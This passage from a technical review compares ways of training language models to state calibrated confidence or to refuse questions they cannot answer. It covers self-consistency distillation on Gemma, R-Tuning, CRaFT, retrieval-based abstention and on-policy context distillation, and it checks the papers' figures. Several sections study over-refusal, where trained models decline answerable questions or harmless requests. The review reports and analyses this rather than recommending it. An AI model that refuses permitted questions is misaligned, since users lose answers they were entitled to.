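| Plain prompt | 0.52 | 23.6% | 44.7% | 66.1% |
| Hedging prompt | 0.58 | 24.9% | 48.0% | 69.2% |
| FUT, hedge inside the sentence | 0.78 | 21.9% | 41.4% | 65.7% |
| FUT, hedge at the end | 0.73 | 23.1% | 41.1% | 64.9% |

FUT clearly beats the hedging prompt here and on the other two question sets. It also beat the prompt on two smaller models when the hedges were inside the sentence, but when they were at the end, FUT and the prompt both scored 0.59 on one of those models, Tülu 3 8B. The comparison covers only one hedging prompt, though, and the I-CALM experiments showed that a prompt's wording can matter a lot.

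Eikema and colleagues report an accuracy loss of 0.5 to 3.6 points relative to the plain prompt. The hedging prompt is the fairer comparison, because a user who wants hedges would otherwise use it. The loss relative to that prompt is 1.8 to 6.9 points. The scoring may exaggerate this loss, since it counts a response as right if the correct answer appears anywhere in it, and longer responses have more chances to include the right name.

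The choice of hedges is a more practical problem. With hedges inside the sentence, the model labelled 34% of its PopQA answers "impossible" and another 20% "almost impossible". "It is impossible that he died in 1871" sounds as though the model has ruled out 1871, when 1871 is actually a guess in which it has very little confidence. A developer can pick better words without losing faithfulness, since a scale running from "highly improbable" to "definite" scored 0.80. But if more than half of the answers have almost no support from the other samples, many users would probably prefer "I don't know".

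Like any training on raw agreement, FUT leaves the model as sure of a misprinted date as it was before.

### The planned Gemma run and the unplanned one

Both methods give the model examples of low and high confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, by Jon-Paul Cacioli, includes a run with almost no low-confidence examples. Cacioli pre-registered the study, filing the plan and success criteria before collecting the data. The model was Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Google. Before training, it stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of test questions, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554.

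Cacioli sampled ten answers from the model for each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions and counted how many were correct. The target confidence was 5% if none were correct, 15% if one was, and so on up to 95% for all ten. Each training example paired the model's most common answer with that target. The plan was also to keep a question only if the most common answer was correct, so that the model wouldn't train on wrong answers.

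The filter removed 893 questions, including all 729 that the model had got wrong ten times out of ten. Of the 1,107 that remained, 963 had the maximum target of 95%. A model can fit such data well by writing "95%" for every question, and Gemma more or less learned to do that. AUROC fell to 0.509, and the study should have stopped there under its pre-registered rules.

Cacioli then removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions. This rerun was unplanned, and the paper labels it exploratory. As a control, Cacioli also trained a model on the same questions and answers with the confidence targets shuffled among them. Each trained model answered 1,000 new TriviaQA questions.

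| | Before training | Planned run | Rerun without the filter | Shuffled targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.554 | 0.509 | 0.774 | 0.501 |
| Accuracy | 57.2% | 49.6% | 49.7% | Not given |
| Answers with near-maximum confidence | 97.7% | 98.4% | 49.8% | Not given |

The control model, trained on shuffled targets, fitted them as closely as the other model fitted its own, but its confidence on new questions was no better than chance. So the rerun's gain depends on which questions had which targets, and can't come from learning the format or learning that some answers should have 5% and others 95%. The model trained on unshuffled targets might still be responding to surface features that hard questions share. Its AUROC was only 0.616 on MMLU, which wasn't used in training.

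After fine-tuning, the model's stated confidence was almost binary. It gave 5% on 494 questions and 95% on 498. It answered 22.3% of the first group and 77.1% of the second correctly, so its confidence was about 17 points too low in the first and about 18 points too high in the second. Cacioli traces this pattern to the training targets, 85% of which were at one extreme or the other. A user could still use the output to separate answers that are probably right from those that are probably wrong.

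Accuracy fell by 7.5 points in the rerun, which included wrong answers in the training data, and by 7.6 points in the planned run, where every training answer was correct. Some aspect of the fine-tuning other than the wrong answers probably caused the loss. The loss also complicates the AUROC result, since the trained model gives different answers and its errors may be easier to spot. Cacioli argues that the control partly rules this out, because the shuffled model went through the same training without any gain. That argument would be more convincing if the paper gave the shuffled model's accuracy on TriviaQA.

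The paper reports that the rerun gained 0.168 in AUROC, with a 95% interval from 0.132 to 0.203, but the difference between 0.774 and 0.554 is 0.220, which is outside that interval. The counts of right and wrong answers at 5% and 95% do give an AUROC of 0.774, so at least that figure seems sound.

### Two claims about the Gemma result

The procedure sets its targets by counting correct samples, which requires an answer key, although the paper says that the targets come from the model's own sampling distribution and "not from an external correctness oracle". If Gemma gives the same wrong date ten times, the samples agree completely, yet the target is 5%. This may well be a better target than agreement, but it needs as many labels as Hager and colleagues' method, and it doesn't measure self-consistency, despite the paper's title.

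The same problem affects the paper's benchmark for success. Cacioli gives ten-sample self-consistency an AUROC of 0.999 on the test questions and says that the trained model recovers 77.5% of it in a single pass. The 0.999 appears to come from counting how many of the ten samples are correct, so the score depends on grading answers to the same question whose grade it is supposed to predict. Such a score can't be computed for a user's question without knowing the correct answer. Scores based only on agreement between samples do much worse. In *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, the spread of 32 samples from the same Gemma model had an AUROC of 0.676 on TriviaQA, though with different prompts and grading.

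The 77.5% is simply 0.774 divided by 0.999. Since a useless score has an AUROC of 0.5, this formula would credit a coin toss with recovering half the signal. Measured from chance, the share is

(0.774 − 0.5) / (0.999 − 0.5) = 0.55

Even the 55% figure measures how much was recovered of a signal that includes the answer key, so it doesn't show how much of what sampling reveals is reflected in the model's stated confidence.

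Cacioli's probes offer a better comparison because, like the fine-tuned model, they learned from labelled answers to the 2,000 training questions and need only one pass. The probe that Cacioli had designated as the main one reached 0.805, and the best of six reached 0.837. Both beat the fine-tuned model's 0.774 without changing the probed model's answers. Hager and colleagues found the opposite. Their separate network, trained on the activations, reached only 0.555 to 0.669, below their fine-tuned models in every case. These results don't show which approach is better in general, but it makes sense to train a probe first, since it takes little compute and can't make the answers worse.

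### Whether one pass can hold what ten samples reveal

All this training assumes that a model can work out its confidence in a single reply. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, doubt that it can. They contrast two accounts of where stated confidence comes from. In the first, the model can access a hidden belief about its uncertainty and put it into words. In the second, it has no such access and can give a reliable number only after writing out alternative answers, much as a sampling program does.

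One study tested a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 on 270 questions from five datasets. It controlled how long the model reasoned before answering by cutting the reasoning off at a set length and adding the word "Wait" when the model would have stopped early. The AUROC of the model's stated confidence rose from 0.56 without reasoning to as much as 0.88 with long reasoning.

Results on factual questions suggest that reasoning did more than improve the answers. With about 220 tokens per question, accuracy hardly changed (51% to 53%), while AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.84. Ten short samples, about 177 tokens in total, reached 0.89. In another test, GPT-4o mini had to infer R1's answer from the reasoning alone. Its uncertainty about that answer predicted R1's errors nearly as well as R1's own stated confidence did (AUROC 0.841 versus 0.851).

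Podolak and Verma conclude that "there is no latent uncertainty information available for the model", but their experiments show only that this model doesn't report such information when prompted. They didn't fine-tune it or train a probe on its activations. Gemma's stated confidence was just as poor before training, but a probe on its activations reached 0.805. The GPT-4o mini test doesn't rule out a hidden signal either. Its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.57 with R1's, and two sets of scores can be equally good at finding errors but reflect partly different information.

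The answer probably also depends on the type of question. When a model answers "1874" without reasoning, its weights and the question fix the probability of every possible answer before sampling starts. If the model puts about 60% of its probability on the digits of 1874 just before writing the year, ten samples only estimate that probability. On a maths problem, however, each sample may follow its own line of reasoning. The spread of final answers then depends on hundreds of steps the model hasn't taken yet, and a single pass over the problem can't be expected to anticipate them all. This fits Podolak and Verma's finding that stated confidence came close to semantic entropy after about 200 tokens of reasoning on factual questions, but only after 3,500 on maths.

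Training can also be combined with reasoning. The Llama and Ministral models in *Uncertainty Distillation* wrote brief reasoning before giving an answer and a confidence, so their results don't show what a trained model can state without reasoning first.

### A small student that predicts the spread

*Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* measures how much of the spread in a language model's sampled answers can be predicted before the model starts answering. Phillips, Wu and colleagues trained a separate student network, with between 0.6 and 10 million parameters, that takes the language model's activations at the last token of the question and predicts how the answers would be distributed.

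To train it, they drew 32 answers to each of 4,000 questions, and an embedding model turned each answer into a vector, so that answers with similar meanings lie close together. The student predicts the distribution of these vectors as a mixture of K bell-shaped clusters:

q(z | h) = Σ πₖ(h) · N(z; μₖ(h), σₖ²(h))

Here h is the activations and z is an answer's vector. The student computes each cluster's weight πₖ, centre μₖ and width σₖ from h. The uncertainty score is −log ∫ q(z | h)² dz, which is low when two random draws would probably land close together. Applying the same idea to the composer's four dates gives −log(0.6² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1²) = −log 0.42 ≈ 0.87. Ten identical answers would give 0.

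On TriviaQA, the student's average AUROC across seven models was 0.708, slightly above the 0.699 for the spread of the 32 sampled vectors. On an open-ended version of MMLU, it did a little worse than the samples, at 0.623 against 0.647. Semantic entropy did better on both, at 0.804 and 0.663. Probes trained to predict semantic entropy from one pass reached 0.759 and 0.628. Measured from the chance level of 0.5, the probes achieved 85% of semantic entropy's advantage on TriviaQA and 79% on MMLU. So, at least for questions with short answers, most of what these samples reveal seems to be present in the activations before sampling.

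The researchers' explanation for why the student sometimes outperforms its training signal is that it has to generalise from other questions. When a model gives the same wrong answer 32 times, the sampled spread is zero, but the student will predict some spread if the model's answers to similar questions were scattered. For example, a student might slightly doubt a misprinted date because the model is usually unsure about minor composers. This weakens the earlier conclusion that training on sampled confidence leaves a model just as sure of its repeated errors, although the doubt comes from the type of question and would apply to the correct dates too.

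The student is separate from the language model's weights, so it is still a scaffold. It can score questions and also check a given answer against the predicted distribution. This check detected answers that belonged to a different question with an AUROC above 0.95 for most models, but it was poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 0.6 or below.

### Training on the model's own true/false judgement

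A model can also judge an answer after giving it. Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, use this judgement as the training target. Their method, SECL, shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is correct, and reads off the probability of the token "True". Models tend to affirm any answer put in front of them, so SECL also asks about several alternatives and scores the answer relative to those:

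s(a) = P(a)^(1/τ) / [P(a)^(1/τ) + Σ P(d)^(1/τ)]

P is the probability of "True", a is the model's answer, the sum runs over the alternatives d, and τ controls how strongly differences count. If the model gives 1874 an 80% chance of being true and gives four other years 60%, 40%, 20% and 20%, the score with τ = 1 is 0.8 / 2.2, or 0.36. This formula follows the paper's appendix. The main text prints a different formula, whose score could never exceed about 0.51 with four alternatives and the τ used for the smaller Llama model.

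SECL then moves the model's stated confidence c a short way towards the score s. The training target is c plus half of s minus c, with that difference capped at 0.15 in either direction. If the stated confidence is 0.9 and the score is 0.36, the target is 0.825. SECL updates the model while it is in use. When the entropy of the model's output suggests a new kind of question, SECL trains on the next 50 questions, skipping those where c and s roughly agree, and then stops. In tests on a stream of 2,000 questions, it was in this training mode for between 6% and 26% of them.

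| Model | Calibration error before | After | AUROC before | AUROC of the target | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.170 | 0.050 | 0.510 | 0.694 | 0.587 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.225 | 0.083 | 0.684 | 0.718 | 0.643 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.256 | 0.056 | 0.558 | 0.650 | 0.548 |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 0.251 | 0.110 | 0.600 | 0.675 | 0.521 |

After training, all four models have lower calibration error than the signal they were trained on, which supports Hedna and colleagues' claim that the trained model surpasses that signal. But all four have a lower AUROC than the signal, and three have a lower AUROC than before training, a trade-off the researchers acknowledge.

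A model that stated its average accuracy on every question would be perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score would be about 0.244 for Llama 3B, 0.229 for Llama 8B, 0.250 for Gemma and 0.223 for Phi. After SECL, the scores were 0.241, 0.222, 0.254 and 0.251. SECL barely beat the constant answer on the Llama models and did worse on the other two. Unlike SECL, the constant answer requires knowing the model's accuracy, but neither would help much if a user wants to know which answers to check.

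The researchers also tried SECL with the agreement of ten samples as the target. Llama 3B's calibration error rose to 0.432, from 0.170 before training. They conclude that sample agreement is overconfident and that SECL passes this overconfidence on to the model. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Before any training, agreement had a calibration error of only 0.093 and a higher AUROC (0.728) than the true/false score. SECL's scale also stops at 95%, so a model that stated the maximum on every question would have had an error of about 0.39, which is still below 0.432. Training must therefore have done something worse than copy an overconfident target. The result is a reason for caution about using this target with SECL, but FUT trained on sample agreement without any such collapse.

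The calibration of SECL's true/false signal also varies a lot between models. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), a similar check on science questions had a calibration error of 0.06 to 0.08 for Phi-2 and 0.32 to 0.34 for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Hedna's team found that for Qwen 2.5 3B the check was slightly worse calibrated than the model's stated confidence, so there was nothing useful to distil. SECL runs without labels, but a developer needs some to detect this problem and to choose τ. The value chosen for each model is the one with the lowest calibration error among those tried, and a value that suits one model can be bad for another.

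Because the weights keep changing during use, the same model can also end up with different weights depending on the order of the questions it sees. Reversing the order of the four question sets raised Llama 8B's calibration error from 0.083 to 0.189. A conformal threshold set at one point in the stream would lose its guarantee at the next update.

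## Teaching refusals with labelled examples and preference pairs

A developer can also train a model to refuse to answer instead of stating its confidence. Each training question then needs to be labelled "answer" or "refuse" rather than given a number.

### R-Tuning's two kinds of label

Most later work modifies a recipe that Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) introduced in *R-Tuning*. They asked a model each training question once and checked its reply against the answer key. Questions it got right went into a "certain" set and the rest into an "uncertain" set. One version, replacement, swaps the answer to every uncertain question for a refusal. The main version, padding, keeps the correct answer and adds "I am sure" or "I am unsure", depending on the set. If the model had said that a composer died in 1847 and the correct year was 1874, the padded example would read "1874. I am unsure."

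Padding can teach a model degrees of confidence. If the model answers 60% of a group of similar questions correctly, 60% of those examples end in "sure", and training pushes the probability of that word towards 0.6. A program can read this probability and apply any threshold to it, but a user who sees only the text can't.

Zhang and colleagues compared R-Tuning with fine-tuning on the same answers without the added phrases. They measured average precision, which is high when right answers have higher confidence than wrong ones. For LLaMA 13B, an early open-weight model, R-Tuning raised average precision from 51.9% to 68.9% on the MMLU subjects used in training and from 67.4% to 77.4% on other subjects. The 7-billion-parameter version gained only one to two points on MMLU, and its score fell from 78.1% to 74.6% on new topics in ParaRel, a set of short factual questions.

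### Similar questions with opposite labels

Replacement often makes models refuse questions they could have answered. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, cite an experiment in which replacement cut the share of TriviaQA questions a model answered correctly from 45% to 29%. They blame this on two faults in the labels.

Similar questions can have opposite labels. Suppose a training set asks for a date for each of five minor composers from the same city, and the model's activations for the five questions are almost identical. The model answers one correctly and four incorrectly, so one target is a year and four are "I don't know". If the model can't distinguish the questions, it fits the data best by giving refusal a probability of 80% on all five. A system that always picks the most probable reply will then refuse all five, including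 the one the model could answer correctly. The four-to-one ratio matches the training sets that Zhu's team used. Even with equal numbers of answers and refusals, refusal might still be the most probable reply, because all the refusals share one wording while each answer has its own year.

Their remedy selects questions by the model's certainty as well as its correctness. For open questions, certainty is the average similarity between ten sampled answers. They keep the correctly answered questions with the highest certainty and the wrongly answered ones with the lowest, and drop the rest.

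This filter also tends to drop repeated errors, such as a misprinted date, because the model's certainty on them is high.

### Labels that go out of date

The labels can also become outdated, because fine-tuning changes what the model can answer. Suppose that before training, the model gets a composer's birth date right in four attempts out of ten. With a threshold of 50%, the label is "I don't know". Partway through training, the model's recall has improved and it would be right six times out of ten, but the label still trains it to refuse.

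Zhu and colleagues find such questions in advance by fine-tuning a copy of the model on questions it already answers correctly and confidently. They then test the copy on the whole training set and drop any refusal example whose question now scores higher. With Llama 3 8B, 69% of the MMLU questions that had started below 50% scored higher after this fine-tuning.

That figure probably exaggerates the problem. The MMLU score is the probability of the correct option, so a rise from 0.20 to 0.21 counts as an improvement, and random changes alone would raise about half the scores. On TriviaQA, where the score is the share of ten answers that are correct, only 12% to 23% of such questions improved. The printed algorithm also drops questions whose score stays the same. On TriviaQA, that would remove questions the model gets wrong all ten times before and after rehearsal, which are the clearest cases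 for refusing. A diagram in the paper shows only the improved questions being dropped, so the code may do the same.

CRaFT, the full method, applies both filters. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B as percentages of all questions, and refusals make up the rest.

| Method | MMLU, right | MMLU, wrong | TriviaQA, right | TriviaQA, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 66.8 | 33.1 | 66.8 | 33.2 |
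| Prompt permitting "I don't know" | 50.0 | 17.0 | 53.9 | 20.8 |
| Training, labels from correctness alone | 63.9 | 21.6 | 45.4 | 13.2 |
| Training, CRaFT | 53.3 | 9.6 | 43.5 | 10.9 |

Compared with the simpler labels, CRaFT cuts wrong answers on MMLU by more than half, or 12.0 points, but it also cuts right answers by 10.6 points. Slightly more than half of its additional refusals therefore replace wrong answers, compared with about a quarter if the model had refused at random.

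The paper presents CRaFT as a cure for over-refusal, which is misleading. Across two models and four test sets, CRaFT produced fewer right answers than the simpler labels in seven of eight comparisons. It does better on the paper's own score, which subtracts a penalty for wrong answers from the share of right ones:

score = right − wrong × (right before training / wrong before training)

For CRaFT on MMLU this gives 53.3 − 9.6 × (66.8 / 33.1), or about 34, compared with 20 for the simpler labels. The penalty for each wrong answer is about two right answers. CRaFT would still score higher at any penalty above 10.6 / 12.0, or 0.88.

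### Doubtful claims in longer answers

A biography of a composer may contain ten claims the model has learned and two it hasn't, so refusing to write it would also withhold the ten. *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) labels individual claims rather than whole answers. It starts with detailed human-written answers, which developers use to train models to give informative replies. These answers often include facts the model never learned, and training on them may make it more likely to invent similar details.

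UNIT splits each answer into claims and scores how uncertain the untrained model is about each one. Suppose an answer contains the claim that a composer "died in 1874". After "died in", the model gives 1874 a probability of 0.3, other years a total of 0.2, and words such as "Vienna" a total of 0.5. UNIT ignores the last group because "died in Vienna" is a different kind of claim, so 1874 gets a value of 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6. UNIT then multiplies the values of all the claim's tokens and subtracts the product from 1 to get the claim's uncertainty. If the other tokens all have a value of 1, the uncertainty is 0.4.

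UNIT treats the most uncertain quarter of all claims in the training data as doubtful. The cutting version deletes these claims, and another language model rewrites what is left. The flagging version keeps the whole answer and lists the doubtful claims at the end.

The table shows results after training on the full LFRQA dataset of long answers. The models wrote biographies, and an automated tool checked the claims. GPT-4o compared each biography with one from a reference model and judged which was more informative, ignoring whether the claims were true. A tie counted as half a win. For the flagging version, both measures exclude the list of flagged claims.

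| Model | Training data | True claims | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original answers | 50.2% | 15.6% |
| | Doubtful claims cut | 70.5% | 10.0% |
| | Doubtful claims flagged | 49.8% | 15.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Original answers | 49.6% | 47.5% |
| | Doubtful claims cut | 54.4% | 39.7% |
| | Doubtful claims flagged | 44.9% | 36.0% |

Cutting made the biographies more accurate, especially Llama's, but also less informative, and a reader can't tell what is missing. Wu and colleagues found that flagging had no significant overall effect on the answers themselves, though Qwen's scores fell on both measures here.

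The flags were much better at marking uncertain claims than false ones. For Llama, their balanced accuracy was 69% for uncertainty but only 54% for falsehood, where 50% is chance. At 54%, the model flagged false claims only about 8 percentage points more often than true ones. Much of this weakness comes from the labels. Even the best possible threshold on the uncertainty score would have reached only 64%, flagging false claims about 29 points more often than true ones.

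### One threshold and one state of knowledge

A refusal label fixes the decision at one threshold, and some thresholds don't correspond to a fixed level of confidence. UNIT marks a quarter of the claims as doubtful, however many of them the model has already learned. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of R-Tuning without an answer key. It sampled ten answers per question and labelled the half of the questions with the highest-entropy answers "unsure", so a model that could answer 95% of the questions correctly would still be trained to express doubt about half of them.

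The label also depends on what the model knew when the developer tested it. It can become obsolete if the weights change, as in the rehearsal experiment, or if a user supplies a document that contains the answer. For example, a model given an encyclopedia article with the composer's date should answer the question, even though its training label was "I don't know".

### Preference pairs for a model with documents

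In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds documents and puts them in the model's prompt. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Divide-Then-Align*, label questions for such systems by whether the model knows the answer and whether the documents contain it. They test the model by sampling answers without documents, and GPT-4o checks the documents. The four combinations lead to different preference pairs:

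| Model knows the answer | Documents contain it | Preferred response | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Correct answer | "I don't know" |
| Yes | No | Correct answer | "I don't know"; a wrong answer given with the documents |
| No | Yes | Correct answer | "I don't know"; wrong answers given with and without the documents |
| No | No | "I don't know" | Wrong answers given with and without the documents; the correct answer |

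The last row rejects even the correct answer, because a model with no basis for it could only be guessing.

The researchers started with a Llama 2 7B that others had already fine-tuned to cope with irrelevant documents, and which never abstained. They trained it on 10,000 preference examples, combining DPO with SFT on the preferred responses and a small extra task of predicting the row. After training, it refused 65% of the questions in the last row. Only 62% of its refusals were in that row, so many of the others may have been unnecessary. Its accuracy on the remaining rows fell from 70.2% to 63.7%, and from 61.7% to 52.8% where only the documents contained the answer.

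The headline score rose from 46.2% to 64.1%, but correct answers in the last row earn no credit, which favours a model trained on the same definition.

Sun and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. Without DPO, the model refused 79% of the last-row questions but answered only 38.8% of the others correctly. Without SFT, it refused just 3.5% of the last-row questions. It seems that SFT taught the model to refuse and DPO kept it from refusing too often. That makes sense, because "I don't know" is a rejected response in three rows of the table, and ordinary SFT never shows the model a response to avoid.

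When the researchers based the labels only on what the model could answer without documents, the main score was 45.8%, slightly below the starting model's. When only the documents contained the answer, the trained model used them correctly 23% of the time.

### When the documents are irrelevant

In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested R-Tuning on Qwen 2.5 7B with different sets of documents. They compared it with training that paired every question with irrelevant documents. The target was still the correct answer if the model knew it and a refusal if it didn't.

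The table shows how often each model refused. "Known" questions are those the original model usually answered correctly without documents. The figures for unknown questions are calculated from the paper's overall refusal rates and the share of refusals that were appropriate.

| Documents | Training | Known questions refused | Unknown questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0% | 5% |
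| | R-Tuning | 11% | 28% |
| | With irrelevant documents | 4% | 17% |
| Ten irrelevant | None | 36% | 37% |
| | R-Tuning | 68% | 76% |
| | With irrelevant documents | 27% | 58% |

When given ten irrelevant documents, the original model refused about a third of the questions it could have answered. R-Tuning almost doubled that share, and the model then refused these questions nearly as often as those it could not answer. Its refusals seem to have depended more on the irrelevant documents than on what it knew. Training with irrelevant documents restored much of the difference between the two refusal rates.

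The model trained with irrelevant documents refused 23% of questions even when one of the ten documents contained the answer, presumably because it had learned to ignore documents. The original model refused none of these questions. Models trained to answer every question with a relevant document present never refused, even when all ten documents were irrelevant.

The model trained with irrelevant documents did better with an external threshold than without one. Zhou and colleagues compared the model's uncertainty with and without the documents to judge whether it knew the answer, and applied a refusal threshold only when it seemed not to know. With ten irrelevant documents, refusals of known questions fell from 27% to 18%, and the combined share of correct answers and appropriate refusals rose from 62% to 73%. They chose the thresholds on separate development questions, under the idealised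 condition that every document was irrelevant.

### Changing the examples that influence abstention

Fine-tuning data usually contains some refusals already, along with confident answers to questions that deserve one. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, looked for the examples with the greatest effect on abstention. They used influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one training example z had slightly more weight:

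influence(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, L is the training loss on the example, and H describes how the total loss curves around the current weights. f measures how much probability the model assigns to suitable refusals to 300 test questions, mostly ones with no known answer or a false premise. A positive score predicts that giving the example more weight will increase abstention.

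One high-scoring example is a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, refused because she is fictional. One of the lowest-scoring examples is a question about whether two obscure pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", answered with a confident comparison.

The researchers selected examples from each end of the ranking, amounting to 2.5% of the data. They then retrained four models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters after deleting the selected examples, doubling their weight, or rewriting their responses. Deleting and doubling had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses as refusals consistently made the models abstain on more unanswerable questions, and rewriting them as direct answers had the opposite effect. Rewriting randomly chosen examples had much smaller effects. The scores were therefore useful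 for choosing which responses to rewrite, even though they poorly predicted the effects of deleting examples or doubling their weight. Since the team changed whole groups of examples, the experiment doesn't show the effect of any single one.

Luo and colleagues found that abstention improved most on the two kinds of question they had targeted and much less on subjective or underspecified ones. They report no systematic loss of precision or general ability, which matters because a model that refused everything would also abstain more on unanswerable questions.

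The same approach had a clearer drawback for safety refusals, in which a model declines a harmful request. Rewriting the highest-scoring examples as refusals raised OLMo 2 7B's score on one set of harmful requests from 0.792 to 0.880, while rewriting random examples raised it only to 0.795. But the model's score on XSTest, which checks for unnecessary refusals of harmless requests, fell from 0.516 to 0.252, although its score on another set of harmless requests rose from 0.644 to 0.764.

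Many of these questions have no answer that any model could know, so a refusal label for them stays correct when the model learns more facts. The experiment doesn't show whether rewriting would work as well for questions like the composer one, where the right label depends on the model.

### Safety refusals and the order of training

A deployed model usually needs to refuse both harmful requests and questions it can't answer. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B to do both. They used CRaFT for missing knowledge and the FalseReject dataset for safety. When safety training came first, the models refused harmful requests well but lost substantial general ability and gave fewer correct factual answers. When knowledge training came first, they learned both kinds of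 refusal and largely kept their other abilities.

The two behaviours overlap inside the models, which may be why the order matters. The researchers compared activations for 213 sets of matched prompts, each with one prompt for each kind of refusal and an answerable version of both. The shift in activations from answering to refusing was similar for the two kinds, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were closest (1 would mean the same direction). A probe trained to recognise safety refusals also recognised knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy. A probe trained on knowledge refusals recognised safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, where chance is 50%.

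Son and colleagues suggest that safety training can suppress responses broadly when knowledge training follows it. A simpler explanation is that the last stage has the most influence. CRaFT's original training data contained four refusals for every answer, so ending training with similar data could make a model refuse too often, whatever came before. Ending with a balanced set of questions and answers would help distinguish between the two explanations, because general ability should recover if the ratio of refusals is the cause.

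## Distilling a prompt or a scaffold into the model

To train refusals from labels, a developer has to decide which questions the model should refuse. Context distillation uses the refusals of a prompted model instead. If I-CALM's instructions make a model abstain on roughly the right questions, the developer can train a copy of it to respond the same way without the instructions.

### Scoring the student against a prompted teacher

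In the original form of context distillation, the prompted teacher writes the responses, and the student trains to predict each token without the prompt. The student therefore trains only on the teacher's text, but in use it has to continue its own. If it opens a reply in a way the teacher never would, its training doesn't cover what should come next.

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, propose a version called OPCD, in which the student writes the training text:

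1. The student receives a question x without the prompt and generates a response y.
2. The teacher receives the prompt c, the same question and the student's response. At every position, it computes its own probabilities for the next token.
3. The algorithm compares the two models' probabilities at each position and adjusts the student's weights to bring them closer to the teacher's.

The loss is

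L = E [ (1/|y|) · Σₜ KL( student(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ teacher(· | c, x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ) ]

Here E averages over questions and the student's responses, and |y| is the length of the response. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution q is from another, p:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(v) · log( q(v) / p(v) )

The sum runs over all tokens v, although OPCD includes only the student's 256 most probable ones. The divergence is zero when the distributions match, but swapping them changes its value because the first distribution weights each token. The original method puts the teacher first, while OPCD puts the student first, so tokens the student rarely produces contribute little to OPCD's sum.

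Suppose the prompt says to decline when less than 70% sure, and the student answers the composer question with "1874". At the first position, the teacher gives less probability than the student to a digit and more to the "I" of "I don't know", so training shifts the student's probabilities in the same direction. At the later positions, the reply already contains part of a year and both models will probably continue it similarly, so nearly all the information about refusing is in the first token.

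### What OPCD achieved

Ye and colleagues distilled two prompts that other researchers had optimised, one for medical exam questions and one for recognising harmful text. The teacher was a frozen model of the same size as the student. The table shows accuracy on about 500 test questions per task.

| Model and task | No prompt | With prompt | Original distillation | OPCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, medical | 68.4% | 72.2% | 75.2% | 76.7% |
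| Llama 3.2 3B, medical | 59.4% | 66.4% | 71.0% | 76.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, medical | 46.4% | 52.6% | 58.5% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, safety | 70.7% | 75.3% | 77.2% | 79.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, safety | 30.7% | 69.5% | 83.3% | 83.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, safety | 69.1% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 78.1% |

OPCD did better than the original method in five of six comparisons, though some margins are small (a difference of 1.5 points is seven or eight questions).

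Both kinds of student also outperformed the prompted model. Ye's team found the same when they distilled notes on solving maths problems, and attribute it to the extra questions the student trains on. Higher accuracy is welcome, but it means a student's behaviour can differ noticeably from its teacher's. For example, a student distilled from a model prompted to abstain might refuse more or less often than that model.

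The method also worked on advice that a model had written for itself after playing text games. Qwen3 4B solved 9.4% of Sokoban puzzles (pushing a box to a target) without the advice, 48.4% with it in the prompt and 53.9% after OPCD. For the maths and game experiments, the researchers saved the model every two steps and reported the version with the highest test accuracy, so those results are probably a little too high.

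On-policy training did less damage to other abilities. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that learned the safety prompt through OPCD had about 4 points higher accuracy on medical questions than one that learned it through the original method. Freezing the teacher had a larger effect. Sokoban accuracy was 53.9% with a frozen teacher and 18.8% when the teacher's weights changed along with the student's.

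OPCD also lets a small student learn from a larger teacher. For an abstention prompt, a frozen copy of the student would be a better teacher, because Lin and colleagues warn that a larger teacher's confidence is too high for its student.

### Applying the loss to an abstention prompt

None of the prompts in these experiments were about uncertainty, and a brief literature search found no experiment that distils an abstention prompt with either loss. The argument here is therefore inferred from the mathematics.

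Suppose that on the composer question the teacher begins with "I don't know" 30% of the time and the student 2% of the time. If refusing and answering are the only two openings, the divergences are:

Teacher first: 0.30 · ln(0.30/0.02) + 0.70 · ln(0.70/0.98) ≈ 0.58 nats

Student first: 0.02 · ln(0.02/0.30) + 0.98 · ln(0.98/0.70) ≈ 0.28 nats

A nat is the unit for natural logarithms. The missing refusals have a weight of 0.30 with the teacher first but only 0.02 with the student first, where the loss comes from the student answering too often. OPCD's loss for the same missing refusals is about half as large.

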